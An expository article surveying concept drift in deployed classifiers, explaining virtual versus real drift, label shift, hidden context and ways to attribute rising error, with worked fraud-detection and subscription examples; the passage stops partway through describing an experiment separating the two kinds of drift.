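# Concept drift in deployed machine-learning models: virtual drift, real drift and the limits of closed-dataset benchmarks

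## What concept drift is

Concept drift is a change over time in the process that generates the data a predictive model works on. Banks, power companies and e-mail providers train such models on past records and apply them to later cases. If that process changes in between, a static model, which is not updated after its initial training, keeps applying the old rule to the new cases, and its accuracy can fall. Most research on concept drift concerns classifiers, which sort cases into classes such as fraudulent and genuine, or rain and no rain.

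### The assumption behind a trained classifier

In supervised classification, a learning algorithm receives examples that each pair an input X, a list of measured features, with a target Y, also called the label, which is the true class of the example. The algorithm uses these pairs to build a rule that assigns a class to any input. When the rule is in use, it must predict Y from X alone because Y is not yet known.

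*Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes a system modelled on the one their industrial partner runs every day. A payment request must first pass security checks (PIN, card status, balance) and hand-written blocking rules. The company then turns each authorised payment into a list of features: the amount, the time, the merchant, and summaries of the card's recent history, such as average weekly spending or the place of the last purchase. A classifier uses these features to estimate the probability of fraud. Investigators take the riskiest payments, phone the cardholders and record whether each payment was fraudulent or genuine. They have time to check very few; the experiments assumed 100 cards a day. Frauds made up about 0.2% of the more than 75 million online payments in the data.

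Machine learning traditionally assumes that all examples are independent draws from a single probability distribution, which is why a rule built from last month's payments should work on tomorrow's. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) states that this assumption covers training, testing and deployment. When it holds, past frequencies are a sound guide to future ones, so if 3% of past payments with certain features were fraudulent, about 3% of future payments with those features will be too. A classifier's error rate on examples held back from training is then also a fair estimate of its error rate in use.

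The guarantee no longer holds after deployment, because the payments now come from a later month, when customers have new habits and thieves have new methods. Collecting more data from last month does not help, since it only describes last month more precisely.

### The definition

Write P_t(X,Y) for the joint distribution of inputs and targets at time t, that is, the probability of every combination of features and class. This distribution is the *concept* that holds at time t. Concept drift occurs between times t and u when

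P_t(X,Y) ≠ P_u(X,Y).

*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2014) defines concept drift as a difference between the two distributions for at least one value of X.

An invented month of 100,000 payments makes the notation concrete. The only feature here is whether the cardholder paid at home or abroad.

| | Genuine | Fraud | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At home | 89,900 | 100 | 90,000 |
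| Abroad | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |

If these counts mirror the underlying probabilities, the joint probability of "abroad and fraud" is 100 in 100,000, or 0.001. The same number comes out in two steps. One payment in ten is foreign, and one foreign payment in a hundred is a fraud: 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. This works for every cell, and it is the factorisation on which most of the theory rests:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X).

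Virtual drift is a change in P(X), the distribution of the inputs, and real drift is a change in P(Y|X), the probability of each class given the input.

The definition concerns the probabilities behind the counts, which nobody observes directly. Two months of payments will hardly ever produce identical tables, even if nothing has changed. If 200 frauds are expected, chance alone typically moves the monthly total by about 14 (the square root of 200), so 215 frauds next month would be no evidence of drift. A deeper difficulty is that only one payment arrives at any instant, and *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) points out that one example does not carry enough information to infer a distribution. To estimate P_t, an analyst has to pool payments from a stretch of time and assume that the concept stayed roughly the same throughout, which is what the analyst is trying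 to find out.

### How concepts change, and why

The definition doesn't specify how fast the change happens. In abrupt drift, one concept replaces another between one example and the next. Gama and colleagues illustrate this with a chemical plant that replaces a sensor with one calibrated differently, and IEEE's reference page *Concept drift* adds a fraud scheme that changes overnight.

Slower change comes in two forms. In a gradual drift the old and the new concept coexist for a while, and the new one supplies a growing share of the examples:

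P_t(X,Y) = (1 − a_t) P_old(X,Y) + a_t P_new(X,Y), with a_t rising from 0 to 1.

Suppose that thieves typically take 200 euros per stolen card, and that one gang after another switches to taking 20 to attract less notice. This is gradual drift, and halfway through it, half the thefts are near 200 euros and half near 20. In incremental drift, the concept itself passes through intermediate stages. If all the gangs instead lower their takings a little every week, the typical theft halfway through is 110 euros, an amount that was rare at the start and will be rare again at the end. The average theft at the midpoint is 110 euros in both cases, so someone who tracked only the average could not tell them apart. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) distinguishes the two by mechanism, with two data-generating models running side by side in gradual drift and one model whose parameters shift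 smoothly in incremental drift.

In recurring drift, an earlier concept returns. For example, a card company's customers buy more and buy differently during the holiday season, then go back to their usual habits. A rule that is no longer useful in January may therefore be worth keeping for the next December.

Researchers do not apply these labels consistently. Gama and colleagues classify a slowly wearing sensor as incremental drift, while Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, classify slowly degrading machinery as gradual drift, and *The Window Dilemma* uses "incremental" and "gradual" interchangeably. Real data also often mix several patterns, so the labels are probably best read as names for idealised cases. A single odd example, such as a customer's one purchase of a grand piano, is an outlier rather than drift, and a classifier that adapted to it would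 get worse.

Concept drift can occur because sensors age or plants replace them, because people's habits change, or because the seasons change. In fraud and spam detection, it also occurs because opponents adapt. Unlike seasonal change, this adaptation depends on the classifier in use. Thieves and spammers look for whatever the current filter lets through, so the change tends to come where the filter is weakest.

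Many of these causes involve what Widmer and Kubat (1996), in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, called hidden context. Their real-world example is a program that learned when to move work from overloaded computers in a cluster to idle ones. What counted as overloaded depended on how heavily the cluster's current work used disks, processors and memory, but the program's inputs contained only queue lengths. When the mix of work changed, so did the correct rule for interpreting those lengths. If the inputs had included the mix of work, one fixed rule might have covered all the cases. Drift therefore depends on which features people choose to record as well as on changes in the world.

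### Streams, windows and late answers

A data stream is a sequence of examples that arrive in time order and whose distribution may change. The stream may have no end, so an algorithm that learns from it usually cannot store every example. In the strictest setting, the algorithm processes each example once, within a fixed amount of memory.

The usual compromise is a window, the stretch of past examples used to train a model or look for drift. A short window follows the current concept closely but provides little evidence. If 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, the latest 10,000 payments contain only about 20 frauds to learn from. The latest million contain about 2,000, but some of those may date from a concept that no longer holds. Widmer and Kubat observe that the best window length depends on the extent of the drift and the current state of learning, both of which can only be judged during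 learning.

Label delay, the time between a prediction and the arrival of the true answer, makes drift harder to detect. A shop that forecasts food sales learns the actual sales almost at once, whereas a lender that predicts bankruptcy within a year has to wait the year. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts the delay at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit.

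The card company gets its labels in two ways. Investigators label payments quickly, but only those the classifier ranked as suspicious, which are a poor sample of all payments. For the rest, the company waits for cardholders to complain. After a set period, such as a month, it counts every undisputed payment as genuine, including any fraud the cardholder never noticed. The company retrains its classifier every day, but it has a complete set of labels only for payments at least that old.

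Dal Pozzolo and colleagues measured the effect of that staleness by comparing two classifiers. One learned from all the payments of the latest seven days with their true labels, which no company can obtain in practice. The other learned from eight days of payments that arrived a week late. The classifier with the fresh data did better on all the measures they used, including the share of real frauds among the payments it flagged. The amount of data cannot explain the gap, since the stale set was a day longer. The researchers had also removed the card number from the inputs, so neither classifier could simply memorise stolen cards. The result is good evidence that card payments drift, but it does not show which part of the concept had moved.

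To score a model on a stream, researchers commonly use prequential evaluation, or test-then-train: the model predicts each new example first, and only afterwards does the example go into training. Every test example is thus new to the model, and the order of time stays intact. The prequential error after n examples is the running sum

S = Σ f(ŷ_t, y_t), for t = 1 to n,

where ŷ_t is the prediction, y_t the true answer and f the penalty for a mismatch. Dividing by n gives an average, which can hide a collapse. Take a model that errs on 5% of its first 10,000 examples and then, after an abrupt drift, on 40% of the next 1,000. It has made 900 errors in 11,000 predictions, an average of 8.2%, while currently failing two times in five. For this reason Gama and colleagues also describe versions that count only a recent window or give old errors less weight.

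In its simplest form, prequential evaluation assumes that each label arrives right after the prediction. If labels are delayed, the training step has to wait. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), Parreira and Prati tested seven lengths of delay on eleven datasets and found that measured performance fell as the delay grew. A prequential score computed with instant labels is likely to overstate the performance of a fraud classifier that will have to wait a month for most of its labels.

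### Where the term comes from

Lu and colleagues trace the idea to Jeffrey Schlimmer and Richard Granger of the University of California, Irvine. *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data* (Schlimmer and Granger, 1986) gives the example of a fox that must revise its idea of prey because the rabbit's coat is brown in summer but not in winter. Schlimmer and Granger were mainly concerned with how to tell drift from noise. A single failed prediction isn't enough to tell whether the failure was a fluke or the first sign that the rule no longer holds.

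They tested a program, STAGGER, on objects that varied in size, colour and shape. The definition it had to learn was first "small and red", then "green or circular", then "medium or large". Its performance dropped immediately after each switch, then recovered as it learned the new definition. When they gave it more than four times as much training on each definition, it recovered more slowly, much as animals do in experiments on relearning. A companion conference paper, *Beyond Incremental Processing* (1986), has "concept drift" in its title.

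Ten years later Widmer and Kubat added two devices that are still in use, a window of currently trusted examples and a store of old rules to reuse when an earlier context returns. They also reported a limit from learning theory, that no method can follow a concept that may change in any way at any moment. No method could keep up, for instance, if the right answer flipped at random between "always yes" and "always no" after every example. Every method for handling drift therefore has to assume that changes are either small or rare. Widmer and Kubat assumed that they are rare, but allowed them to be of any size.

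Separate communities had developed similar methods under different names, and Gama and colleagues tried to unify the vocabulary in their 2014 survey. They succeeded only in part, and terms such as "dataset shift" and "concept shift" are still used with overlapping meanings. The meaning of "concept" has also broadened. Schlimmer and Granger used it for the rule alone, such as "small and red", so a sudden increase in large blue objects would not have changed the concept. Under the definition by joint distribution, that increase also counts as drift.

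## Virtual drift and real drift

The two factors of a concept, P(X) and P(Y|X), can change separately or together. Virtual drift is a change in P(X), and real drift is a change in P(Y|X) for at least some inputs. Any change in the joint distribution involves at least one of the two. In *Characterizing Concept Drift*, Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) call a change in P(X) alone "pure virtual drift" and a change in P(Y|X) alone "pure real drift".

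du Preez, Beling and Cody (2024), in *A Systems Theoretic Approach to Online Machine Learning*, give an example from health insurance. A classifier has learned that unusually expensive claims are suspect. Dishonest providers then stop overcharging for single procedures and bill for several unnecessary extra services instead. Their claims look different but are still expensive, so the old rule still catches them, and the drift is mainly virtual. If the providers switch to prescribing inappropriate drugs, cost is no longer the telltale sign, and the classifier has to learn which treatments fit which diagnoses. In that case both factors have changed.

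In the invented month of 100,000 card payments, about 0.11% of the 90,000 home payments and 1% of the 10,000 foreign payments were frauds, 200 in all. If foreign payments double the next month while the total number of payments and both fraud rates stay the same, the company should expect about 289 frauds, which is pure virtual drift. It should also expect about 289 if the share of foreign payments stays the same but the fraud rate abroad rises to 1.89%, which is pure real drift. A manager who saw only the number of frauds could not tell the two months apart. *Passive learning to address nonstationarity in virtual flow metering applications* (2022) makes the same point about software that estimates flow rates from other measurements, where the target values alone are not enough to identify which kind of drift has occurred.

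### Rival definitions

Most authors agree on the definition of real drift but disagree about virtual drift. Webb and colleagues, du Preez and colleagues, and Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, count any change in P(X) as virtual drift. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, count such a change only if P(Y|X) stays the same. If customers travel more and foreign payments become riskier in the same month, both virtual and real drift have occurred under the broad definition, whereas the narrow one recognises only real drift and has no name for the change in travel. Webb and colleagues defend the broad definition because it is useful to be able to say that both have happened. The narrow case can still be called "pure virtual drift", so this report uses "virtual drift" in the broad sense.

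*Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (Lesort, Caccia and Rish, 2021) defines virtual drift and real drift more narrowly. Under its definitions, real drift requires P(X) to stay fixed, and any mixed change is a combination of elementary changes.

*Learning from Data Streams* (2022) uses a more confusing variant, which defines real drift as a change in P(X|Y), the distribution of inputs within each class, and virtual drift as a change in P(X) that leaves P(X|Y) unchanged. When foreign payments doubled in the example above, the fraud risk of each kind of payment stayed the same, but the foreign share of all frauds rose from 50% to 69%, so P(X|Y) changed. The event is therefore real drift under this definition, though it is purely virtual drift under the others.

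| | Virtual drift | Real drift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Webb and colleagues | P(X) changes | P(Y\|X) changes |
| Iovine and colleagues | P(X) changes, P(Y\|X) does not | P(Y\|X) changes |
| Lesort and colleagues | P(X) changes, P(Y\|X) does not | P(Y\|X) changes, P(X) does not |
| *Learning from Data Streams* | P(X) changes, P(X\|Y) does not | P(X\|Y) changes |

*Frouros* (2022), which describes a Python library for drift detection, uses different terms. It uses "concept drift" only for a change in P(Y|X) and "data drift" for a change in P(X). If such a tool reports no concept drift, that result does not show whether the inputs have changed.

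Part of the disagreement is about whether virtual drift matters. According to *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026), the term originally meant a change in the inputs that makes it necessary to update the model. Later authors reserved it for changes that leave P(Y|X) the same, and some inferred that no update is needed, which nearly reverses the original meaning. Their argument depends on the decision boundary, the line or surface in the space of inputs where the preferred class changes. *McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2017) states that virtual drift does not affect decision boundaries, and *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) adds that a system may not have to handle it at all.

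Žliobaitė (2010), in *Learning under Concept Drift: an Overview*, drops the distinction between virtual and real drift. By Bayes' theorem, P(Y|X) depends on P(X|Y), so a change in what each class looks like will often change the right answer too, and in practice it does not matter what the change is called. Wang, Minku and Yao (2017), in *A Systematic Study of Online Class Imbalance Learning with Concept Drift*, give a good reason for keeping the distinction: old examples may still be valid after virtual drift, but some are no longer correct after real drift. The distinction therefore affects what to do with old data, even though the two kinds of drift often occur together.

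### When only the inputs change

Statisticians know pure virtual drift as covariate shift, "covariates" being another word for the inputs. Consider a business that predicts from socio-economic data whether its customers will renew a subscription. The classifier errs on 2% of the customers in region A of the input space, say settled households, and on 30% of those in region B, say students. Its total error is the average of the two rates, weighted by how common each group is:

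total error = P(A) × 2% + P(B) × 30%.

If the classifier is wrong for 2% of households and 30% of students, a mix of 95% households and 5% students gives an overall error rate of 1.9% + 1.5% = 3.4%. The business then advertises at universities, and the mix moves to 60/40. The error rate rises to 1.2% + 12% = 13.2%, almost four times as high, although the classifier and the behaviour of each group are unchanged. Virtual drift can also lower the error rate. If nearly all the students had left instead, making the mix 99/1, it would have dropped to about 2.3%.

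Whether retraining would lower the 13.2% depends on why the classifier does badly on students. If the training data contained few students, the classifier's rule for them is a rough guess, and the new arrivals supply the missing examples. If students renew or cancel for reasons the recorded features don't capture, 30% may be the best any classifier could do with those features.

The model may also be too simple to suit both groups at once. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022), in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning*, prove with a small example that this can happen. Each input is a point in a square centred on zero, and a fixed rule makes its class positive when its two coordinates have the same sign and negative otherwise. In the first period all points come from the left half of the square, where the positive points are in the lower part. A model limited to a straight-line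 boundary can classify them all correctly by placing the line across the middle and labelling everything below it positive. In the second period all points come from the right half, where the positive points are in the upper part, and the same model gets every point wrong. Its predictions have to be reversed even though P(Y|X) has not changed, and no single straight line works for both periods.

A decision tree, which splits the inputs by a series of yes/no questions, can represent the rule for the whole square, so it can learn the right half without giving up the left. It still needs examples from the right half before it can classify points there correctly. The claim that "virtual drift leaves the boundary unaffected" is therefore true of the best possible boundary, but a boundary learned from limited data, or by a model that can represent only certain shapes, may no longer be good enough.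 In experiments, Hinder and colleagues found that virtual drift lowered the accuracy of nearly every model they tried.

Cossu and colleagues sort virtual drift by where the new inputs fall. In zoom-in virtual drift, the data become concentrated in a region that was already present but sparsely covered. The model has only a coarse approximation of the boundary there, and its flaws begin to count. The business with the new students is a case of this, provided that a shortage of examples explains the 30%. In expansionary virtual drift, inputs arrive from a region that the model has never seen, as in the right half of the square. The expansion is "pure" if all the new data come from the new region and mixed if some still come from the old one. (This "pure" has nothing to do with whether P(Y|X) changes.)

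The probabilistic definitions do not fully cover expansion. If an input had probability zero before the drift, P(Y|X) was undefined there, so there is no earlier value to compare with the new one. In the example of the square, we know the rule stayed the same because Hinder and colleagues specified it in advance. With real data, nobody could tell whether the rule for the new region is the old one or a new one. Cossu and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only the inputs seen so far. If these keep their classes, the drift is virtual, whatever happens in the new region, and if some of them change class, it is real. The model can add to what it has learned when the drift is virtual, but has to discard part of it when the drift is real.

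Zooming in and expanding are harder to tell apart in a sample than in theory. If one customer in 1,000 belongs to a certain group, a training set of 1,000 customers will contain none of them about 37% of the time. If the group then grows, it will appear new relative to the training data, even though it was already in the population.

### When the best decision stays the same

Now suppose P(X) stays fixed, but the share of fraudulent payments among those with a certain set of features x falls from 90% to 70%. This is real drift by the standard definition. The best guess for such a payment is still "fraud", because the opposite guess would be wrong 70% of the time. The classifier's error at x has risen from 10% to 30%, and retraining can't reduce it, since a new model with the same features would give the same answer.

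Definitions based on the boundary have trouble classifying this case. The drift is not real by Cossu and colleagues' test, because no input has changed its best class, and it is not virtual, because P(X) has not changed. Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, use the term "fickle" concept drift for changes that switch the most probable class of some input. Under their formula, fickle drift is a special kind of real drift, and the fall from 0.9 to 0.7 is real but not fickle.

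Retraining is useless here only if accuracy is all that matters. Suppose the classifier reports a probability of fraud and the bank scores it by the squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 for fraud, 0 for genuine). A model that still reports 0.9 has an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, while a retrained model that reports 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.21. Retraining can also change the decision if the two kinds of mistake have unequal costs. If blocking an honest payment costs the bank three times as much as letting a fraud through, the bank should block a payment only when the probability of fraud exceeds 0.75. Relying on the old model's 0.9 would then lead it to block a payment that it should allow at the retrained model's 0.7.

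Hinder and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for two-class models that output probabilities, are scored by squared error, and come from a family flexible enough to approximate any continuous rule. Under these conditions, real drift occurs if and only if there are two stretches of time for which no single model comes close to the best score in both. Without them, the equivalence can fail. In the example of the square, the best straight line changes without real drift, while here real drift occurs without changing the best yes/no answer.

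An existing model's error rate can also stay the same while the best model changes. Suppose that half of a shop's payments are of type A and half of type B, and that 40% of each are fraudulent. The best rule is to call every payment genuine, which gives an error rate of 40%. If the fraud rate then rises to 80% in A and falls to zero in B, that rule's error rate is still 40%, but flagging every type A payment as fraudulent would reduce it to 10%.

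### Label shift

In label shift, also called prior probability shift, the class frequencies P(Y) change but the distribution of examples within each class, P(X|Y), stays the same.

Suppose that a warning signal, such as a delivery address that doesn't match the cardholder's, appears in 80% of frauds and 5% of honest payments. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, Bayes' theorem gives

P(fraud | signal) = (0.8 × 0.01) / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.008 / 0.0575 ≈ 0.14.

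If frauds rise to 10% of payments, and the signal is exactly as common in each class as before, the result is

P(fraud | signal) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.125 = 0.64.

This is real drift because the best guess for a payment with the signal has switched from genuine to fraud, even though neither the thieves nor the honest customers have changed their habits. It is also virtual drift because the share of payments with the signal has risen from 5.75% to 12.5%.

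Several authors nevertheless classify label shift as purely virtual. Wang and colleagues describe a change in P(Y) that affects neither P(X|Y) nor P(Y|X), and Lesort and colleagues define label shift in the same way. Such a change is possible, but only under a condition that is easiest to see in terms of odds:

odds of fraud given X = [P(X | fraud) / P(X | genuine)] × odds of fraud overall.

Label shift changes the last factor but not the bracket. The left side must change too, unless the bracket is zero or infinite, meaning that the input occurs in only one of the two classes. P(Y|X) therefore stays the same everywhere only if the features separate the classes perfectly. Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data*, point out that label shift alters P(Y|X) when classes overlap, as they do in most problems that are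 hard enough to need a classifier. This probably matters in Wang and colleagues' example of a smart building whose sensors become faulty more and more often as damage gets worse. They count this as virtual drift, but if sound and faulty sensors sometimes produce the same reading, that reading should be more likely to come from a faulty sensor as faults become common. They do accept that such drift can make a well-learned boundary unsuitable.

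Souza and colleagues also describe an influential 2012 proposal by Moreno-Torres and others to tie these terms to causes. Under this proposal, covariate shift can occur only where the inputs determine the class, as when a sensor's readings of a person's movements determine which activity the person is performing. Label shift can occur only where the class produces the inputs, as a disease produces symptoms. During an epidemic, more people have the disease but its symptoms are the same, so P(X|Y) should not change. Webb and colleagues reject the causal condition, arguing that in many real tasks some features influence the class, others result from it, and others share a cause with it, while many learning algorithms use only the correlations. This is a good objection to making causes part of the definition, but causal knowledge can still give a reason to expect one distribution rather than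 another to stay the same.

A change in class frequencies does not by itself establish label shift, which also requires P(X|Y) to stay the same. In an example from Webb and colleagues, a factory makes equal numbers of products a and b, and 10% of each are defective. An improvement to product a then halves its defect rate, which lowers the overall rate from 10% to 7.5%. Product a now accounts for a third of the defects instead of half, so P(X|Y) has changed. Because the mix of products stays the same, this is pure real drift.

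### Causes that nobody recorded

Widmer and Kubat's program for moving work between computers saw the length of each computer's queue but not the kind of work in it. Let X be the queue length, Y whether the computer is overloaded, and Z the kind of work, heavy or light. To find the probability that a computer with a given queue is overloaded, split such computers by their value of Z, take the probability for each group, and weight it by the size of the group:

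P_t(Y|X) = Σ_z P(Y|X,z) P_t(z|X).

The first term under the sum has no time index because the relation between the queue, the kind of work and overload is assumed to be fixed. Only the weights P_t(z|X) change. Suppose a computer with five jobs waiting is overloaded with probability 0.9 if the work is heavy and 0.2 if it is light. When 30% of such computers have heavy work, the probability of overload is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. When 70% do, it is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. The best prediction for the same queue length has changed from "not overloaded" to "overloaded", which is real drift for a program whose only input is X.

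If the program had recorded Z, its inputs would have been the pair (X,Z). P(Y|X,Z) is fixed, so the same change in the cluster would have been pure virtual drift. An unrecorded Z leaves the weighted sum unchanged, and so produces no real drift in this way, if Z makes no difference to Y once X is known or if the mix of Z among cases with the same X does not change.

Lesort and colleagues generalise the idea by treating every drift as a change in a hidden context variable. For instance, a user's mood may determine which films the user likes, so a recommendation system that cannot observe moods will receive different responses to the same film as the mood changes.

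Adding time to a model's inputs would turn all real drift into expansionary virtual drift. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer treat time as a random variable, T, so there is no real drift exactly when Y is independent of T given X. If T becomes an input, P(Y|X,T) no longer changes over time, because time is now among the conditions. This does not generally improve prediction, since tomorrow's date is always a value the model has never seen. It does help when the time input repeats, as months do: a model given the month can learn that ice cream sells well in July. *Learning from Data Streams* treats a regular alternation of hot summers and cool winters as part of the concept rather than as drift. Žliobaitė similarly counts seasonality as drift only when its timing is uncertain.

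### New classes and corrupted data

A new class appears when the probability of a class y rises from zero to a positive value. A static model cannot predict the new class, because it was not among the possible outputs when the model was trained. Webb and colleagues treat the appearance of a new class as a special case of concept drift, while Bayram and colleagues place it under changes in P(Y), along with the disappearance of a class. Cossu and colleagues classify it as virtual drift as long as all earlier inputs keep their classes.

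A new class can bring virtual or real drift, depending on whether it changes P(Y|X) for inputs like those the model was trained on. If an insect trap that identifies species by wingbeat starts to catch a species with a frequency never recorded before, the old species are as recognisable as ever, and the drift is virtual. Webb and colleagues give the example of a website that predicts which option a visitor will choose and then adds a new option. Some visitors who pick the new option would have picked an old one last week, and their features are the same as before. The drift is real because P(Y|X) has changed for those familiar inputs.

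Sometimes the classes change only because someone has redefined the labels. Du Preez and colleagues imagine a health insurer that replaces the label "fraudulent" with four types of fraud, such as over-billing and duplicate transactions. Strictly speaking, the old and new distributions cannot be compared, because they are defined over different sets of labels. If the insurer merges the four types back into one, they can be compared again, and the comparison may show that nothing else has changed. The input features can change in the same way, for instance when claims no longer include the provider's address. Du Preez and colleagues suggest relating the two periods through the features they still share.

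Corrupted inputs can make the recorded data drift when the process they describe has not changed. Souza and colleagues discuss a transformation that moves all measurements two units up. If a faulty thermometer does this, the distribution of readings shifts, which is virtual drift. A reading of 20 now stands for a true temperature of 18, so it has the class probabilities that a reading of 18 had before the fault. Unless readings of 18 and 20 had the same class probabilities before, this is also real drift, because the definitions apply to whatever X the model receives. The underlying process is unchanged, however, so an engineer would repair the thermometer or subtract two from its readings rather than retrain the model.

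How long the fault lasts may also matter. Bayram and colleagues report a proposal to count a new concept as drift only if it persists for more than one time step, which would exclude momentary disturbances. Webb and colleagues use the term "blip drift" for a concept that replaces the usual one very briefly, such as during an online shop's one-day sale, and note that researchers disagree on whether it is drift. A sensor that fails for an hour could fit either description, depending on how often it takes a reading.

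Corrupted labels are more dangerous, because a model that adapts to them learns from the errors. Suppose that 90% of the payments with features x are fraudulent, and that investigators begin to mislabel a random quarter of them. The recorded share of frauds will fall from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. It fell by the same amount in the earlier case, where the payments themselves had changed, and the recorded data for those payments would look identical.

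## How much damage each kind of drift does

Virtual drift alone raised the subscription business's error rate from 3.4% to 13.2%, and those errors matter to whoever runs the classifier, whichever kind of drift caused them. Many researchers still treat virtual drift as secondary, because only real drift moves the best possible decision boundary. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), which proposes a way to choose between retraining a model, alerting its operators and restoring an earlier version, even uses the word "drift" for real drift alone. To find out whether the subscription business is typical, researchers need to work out how much of a rise in error each kind of drift has caused.

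### Splitting a rise in error

Take a static model, and let e_t(x) be the probability that its prediction for input x is wrong at time t. The model always gives the same prediction for x, so this probability can change only if P(Y|X) changes at x. The model's total error is the average of these probabilities, weighted by how common each input is:

E_t = Σ_x P_t(x) e_t(x).

To compare time t with a later time u, subtract E_t from E_u. Then add and subtract Σ_x P_u(x) e_t(x), the error the model would have had if the new mix of inputs had arrived and nothing else had changed. The result is

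E_u − E_t = Σ_x [P_u(x) − P_t(x)] e_t(x) + Σ_x P_u(x) [e_u(x) − e_t(x)].

The first sum measures the damage from virtual drift, since only the mix of inputs changes in it, and the second measures the damage from real drift, since only the error rates change.

Suppose the students in the subscription business, whose share of customers grew from 5% to 40%, also change their behaviour, and the error rate among them rises from 30% to 45%. With the households still at 2%, the total error becomes 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 45% = 19.2%, which is 15.8 percentage points above the original 3.4%. With the new customer mix but the old error rates, the total would have been 13.2%, so virtual drift accounts for 9.8 points of the increase. Real drift accounts for the other 6.0 points, which is the 15-point rise among students multiplied by their 40% share.

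The answer is different if the behaviour changes first. Students are then only 5% of the customers, so the same 15-point rise adds just 0.75 points, and the arrival of more students, who are now harder to predict, adds 15.05. The two calculations differ by 5.25 points, which is damage that neither change would have done alone. Nothing in the data determines which kind of drift it should be attributed to. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) describes how to investigate a credit-scoring model that has got worse at separating good borrowers from bad. Its method first tests whether changes in the population explain the loss, then attributes whatever remains to real drift. That is roughly the order that gave 9.8 and 6.0, and it attributes the joint damage to real drift.

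Both calculations need inputs that occur before and after the drift. If 10% of the new customers are companies, and there were none before, e_t(x) is undefined for companies. The business can count the mistakes it now makes on companies, but it cannot tell how many come from the new mix of customers and how many from a new rule.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with both difficulties by comparing error rates on a shared mix of inputs, which gives each input a weight proportional to

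P_t(x) P_u(x) / [P_t(x) + P_u(x)].

The weight is large for inputs that are common in both periods and zero for inputs missing from either. The calculation then has three steps. The first changes the old mix of inputs to the shared mix and keeps the old error rates. The second keeps the shared mix and changes the old error rates to the new ones, which gives the increase due to real drift. The third changes the shared mix to the new mix and keeps the new error rates. In the example, the shared mix is about 89% households and 11% students, and the three steps add 1.6, 1.6 and 12.6 percentage points to the error rate.

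| Mix on which the error rates are compared | Real part | Virtual part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New mix (60/40) | 6.0 | 9.8 |
| Old mix (95/5) | 0.75 | 15.05 |
| Shared mix (89/11) | 1.6 | 14.2 |

Mistakes on companies would all fall into the last step and count as virtual damage. Counting them this way is a convention, since the companies might well follow a different rule. A figure such as "60% of the loss was due to real drift" therefore depends on which mix of inputs the calculation used and how many of the new inputs had any counterpart in the old data.

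P_t(x) and P_u(x) are unknown in practice, so Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to predict whether an input comes from the old data or the new. They treat inputs that it can't classify with confidence as shared, and use its probabilities to set the weights. The method also needs some correct labels from both periods.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on cases where they knew why accuracy had fallen. In one, they trained a model on census records from West Virginia to predict who was employed, leaving education out of the inputs. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia but 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. The method correctly attributed a substantial part of the loss to a change in P(Y|X), since the inputs lacked a relevant cause of employment. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

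In another test, the training data contained only people aged 25 or under. This time the method attributed the drop in accuracy mainly to inputs that were rare or absent in training, and training on more people of all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. When the training data included older people but too many young ones, giving more weight to the older people was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%. The split is partly conventional, but it is useful because it can indicate whether to look for a missing feature, collect new examples or reweight the old ones.

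How the loss splits between virtual and real drift also depends on what counts as an input. Cai and colleagues looked at a neural network for classifying satellite images, trained to compute features that look alike in old and new images. Less of this network's loss came from changes in the distribution of those features than in an ordinary network, but more came from changes in the relation between the features and the classes, so it did no better overall.

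A rise in error is not the only way to measure damage. In the earlier example of the shop with two types of payment, both parts of the split are zero and the error rate stays at 40%, although a new model would have made only 10% errors. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, use a measure that picks this up, the relative regret:

relative regret = (error of the old model on the new data) / (error of the best model for the new data) − 1.

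For the shop, the regret is 40/10 − 1 = 3, or 300%. For the payments whose probability of fraud fell from 90% to 70%, the regret is zero, even though the error tripled.

### Separating the two kinds in recorded streams

Hinder, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2026), in *Real vs. Virtual Drift*, tested directly whether real drift does more harm than virtual drift. Recorded streams seldom contain just one kind of drift, so they had to construct each kind separately. They used a drift detector to cut each stream into batches within which little changed, then shuffled each batch to remove any remaining drift. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict the probability of each class given the input and the batch. They could then take the inputs of one batch and draw labels for them using the class probabilities learned for another. Compared with the early batch, early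 inputs with late labels differ only in P(Y|X), which is pure real drift, while late inputs with early labels differ only in P(X), which is pure virtual drift.

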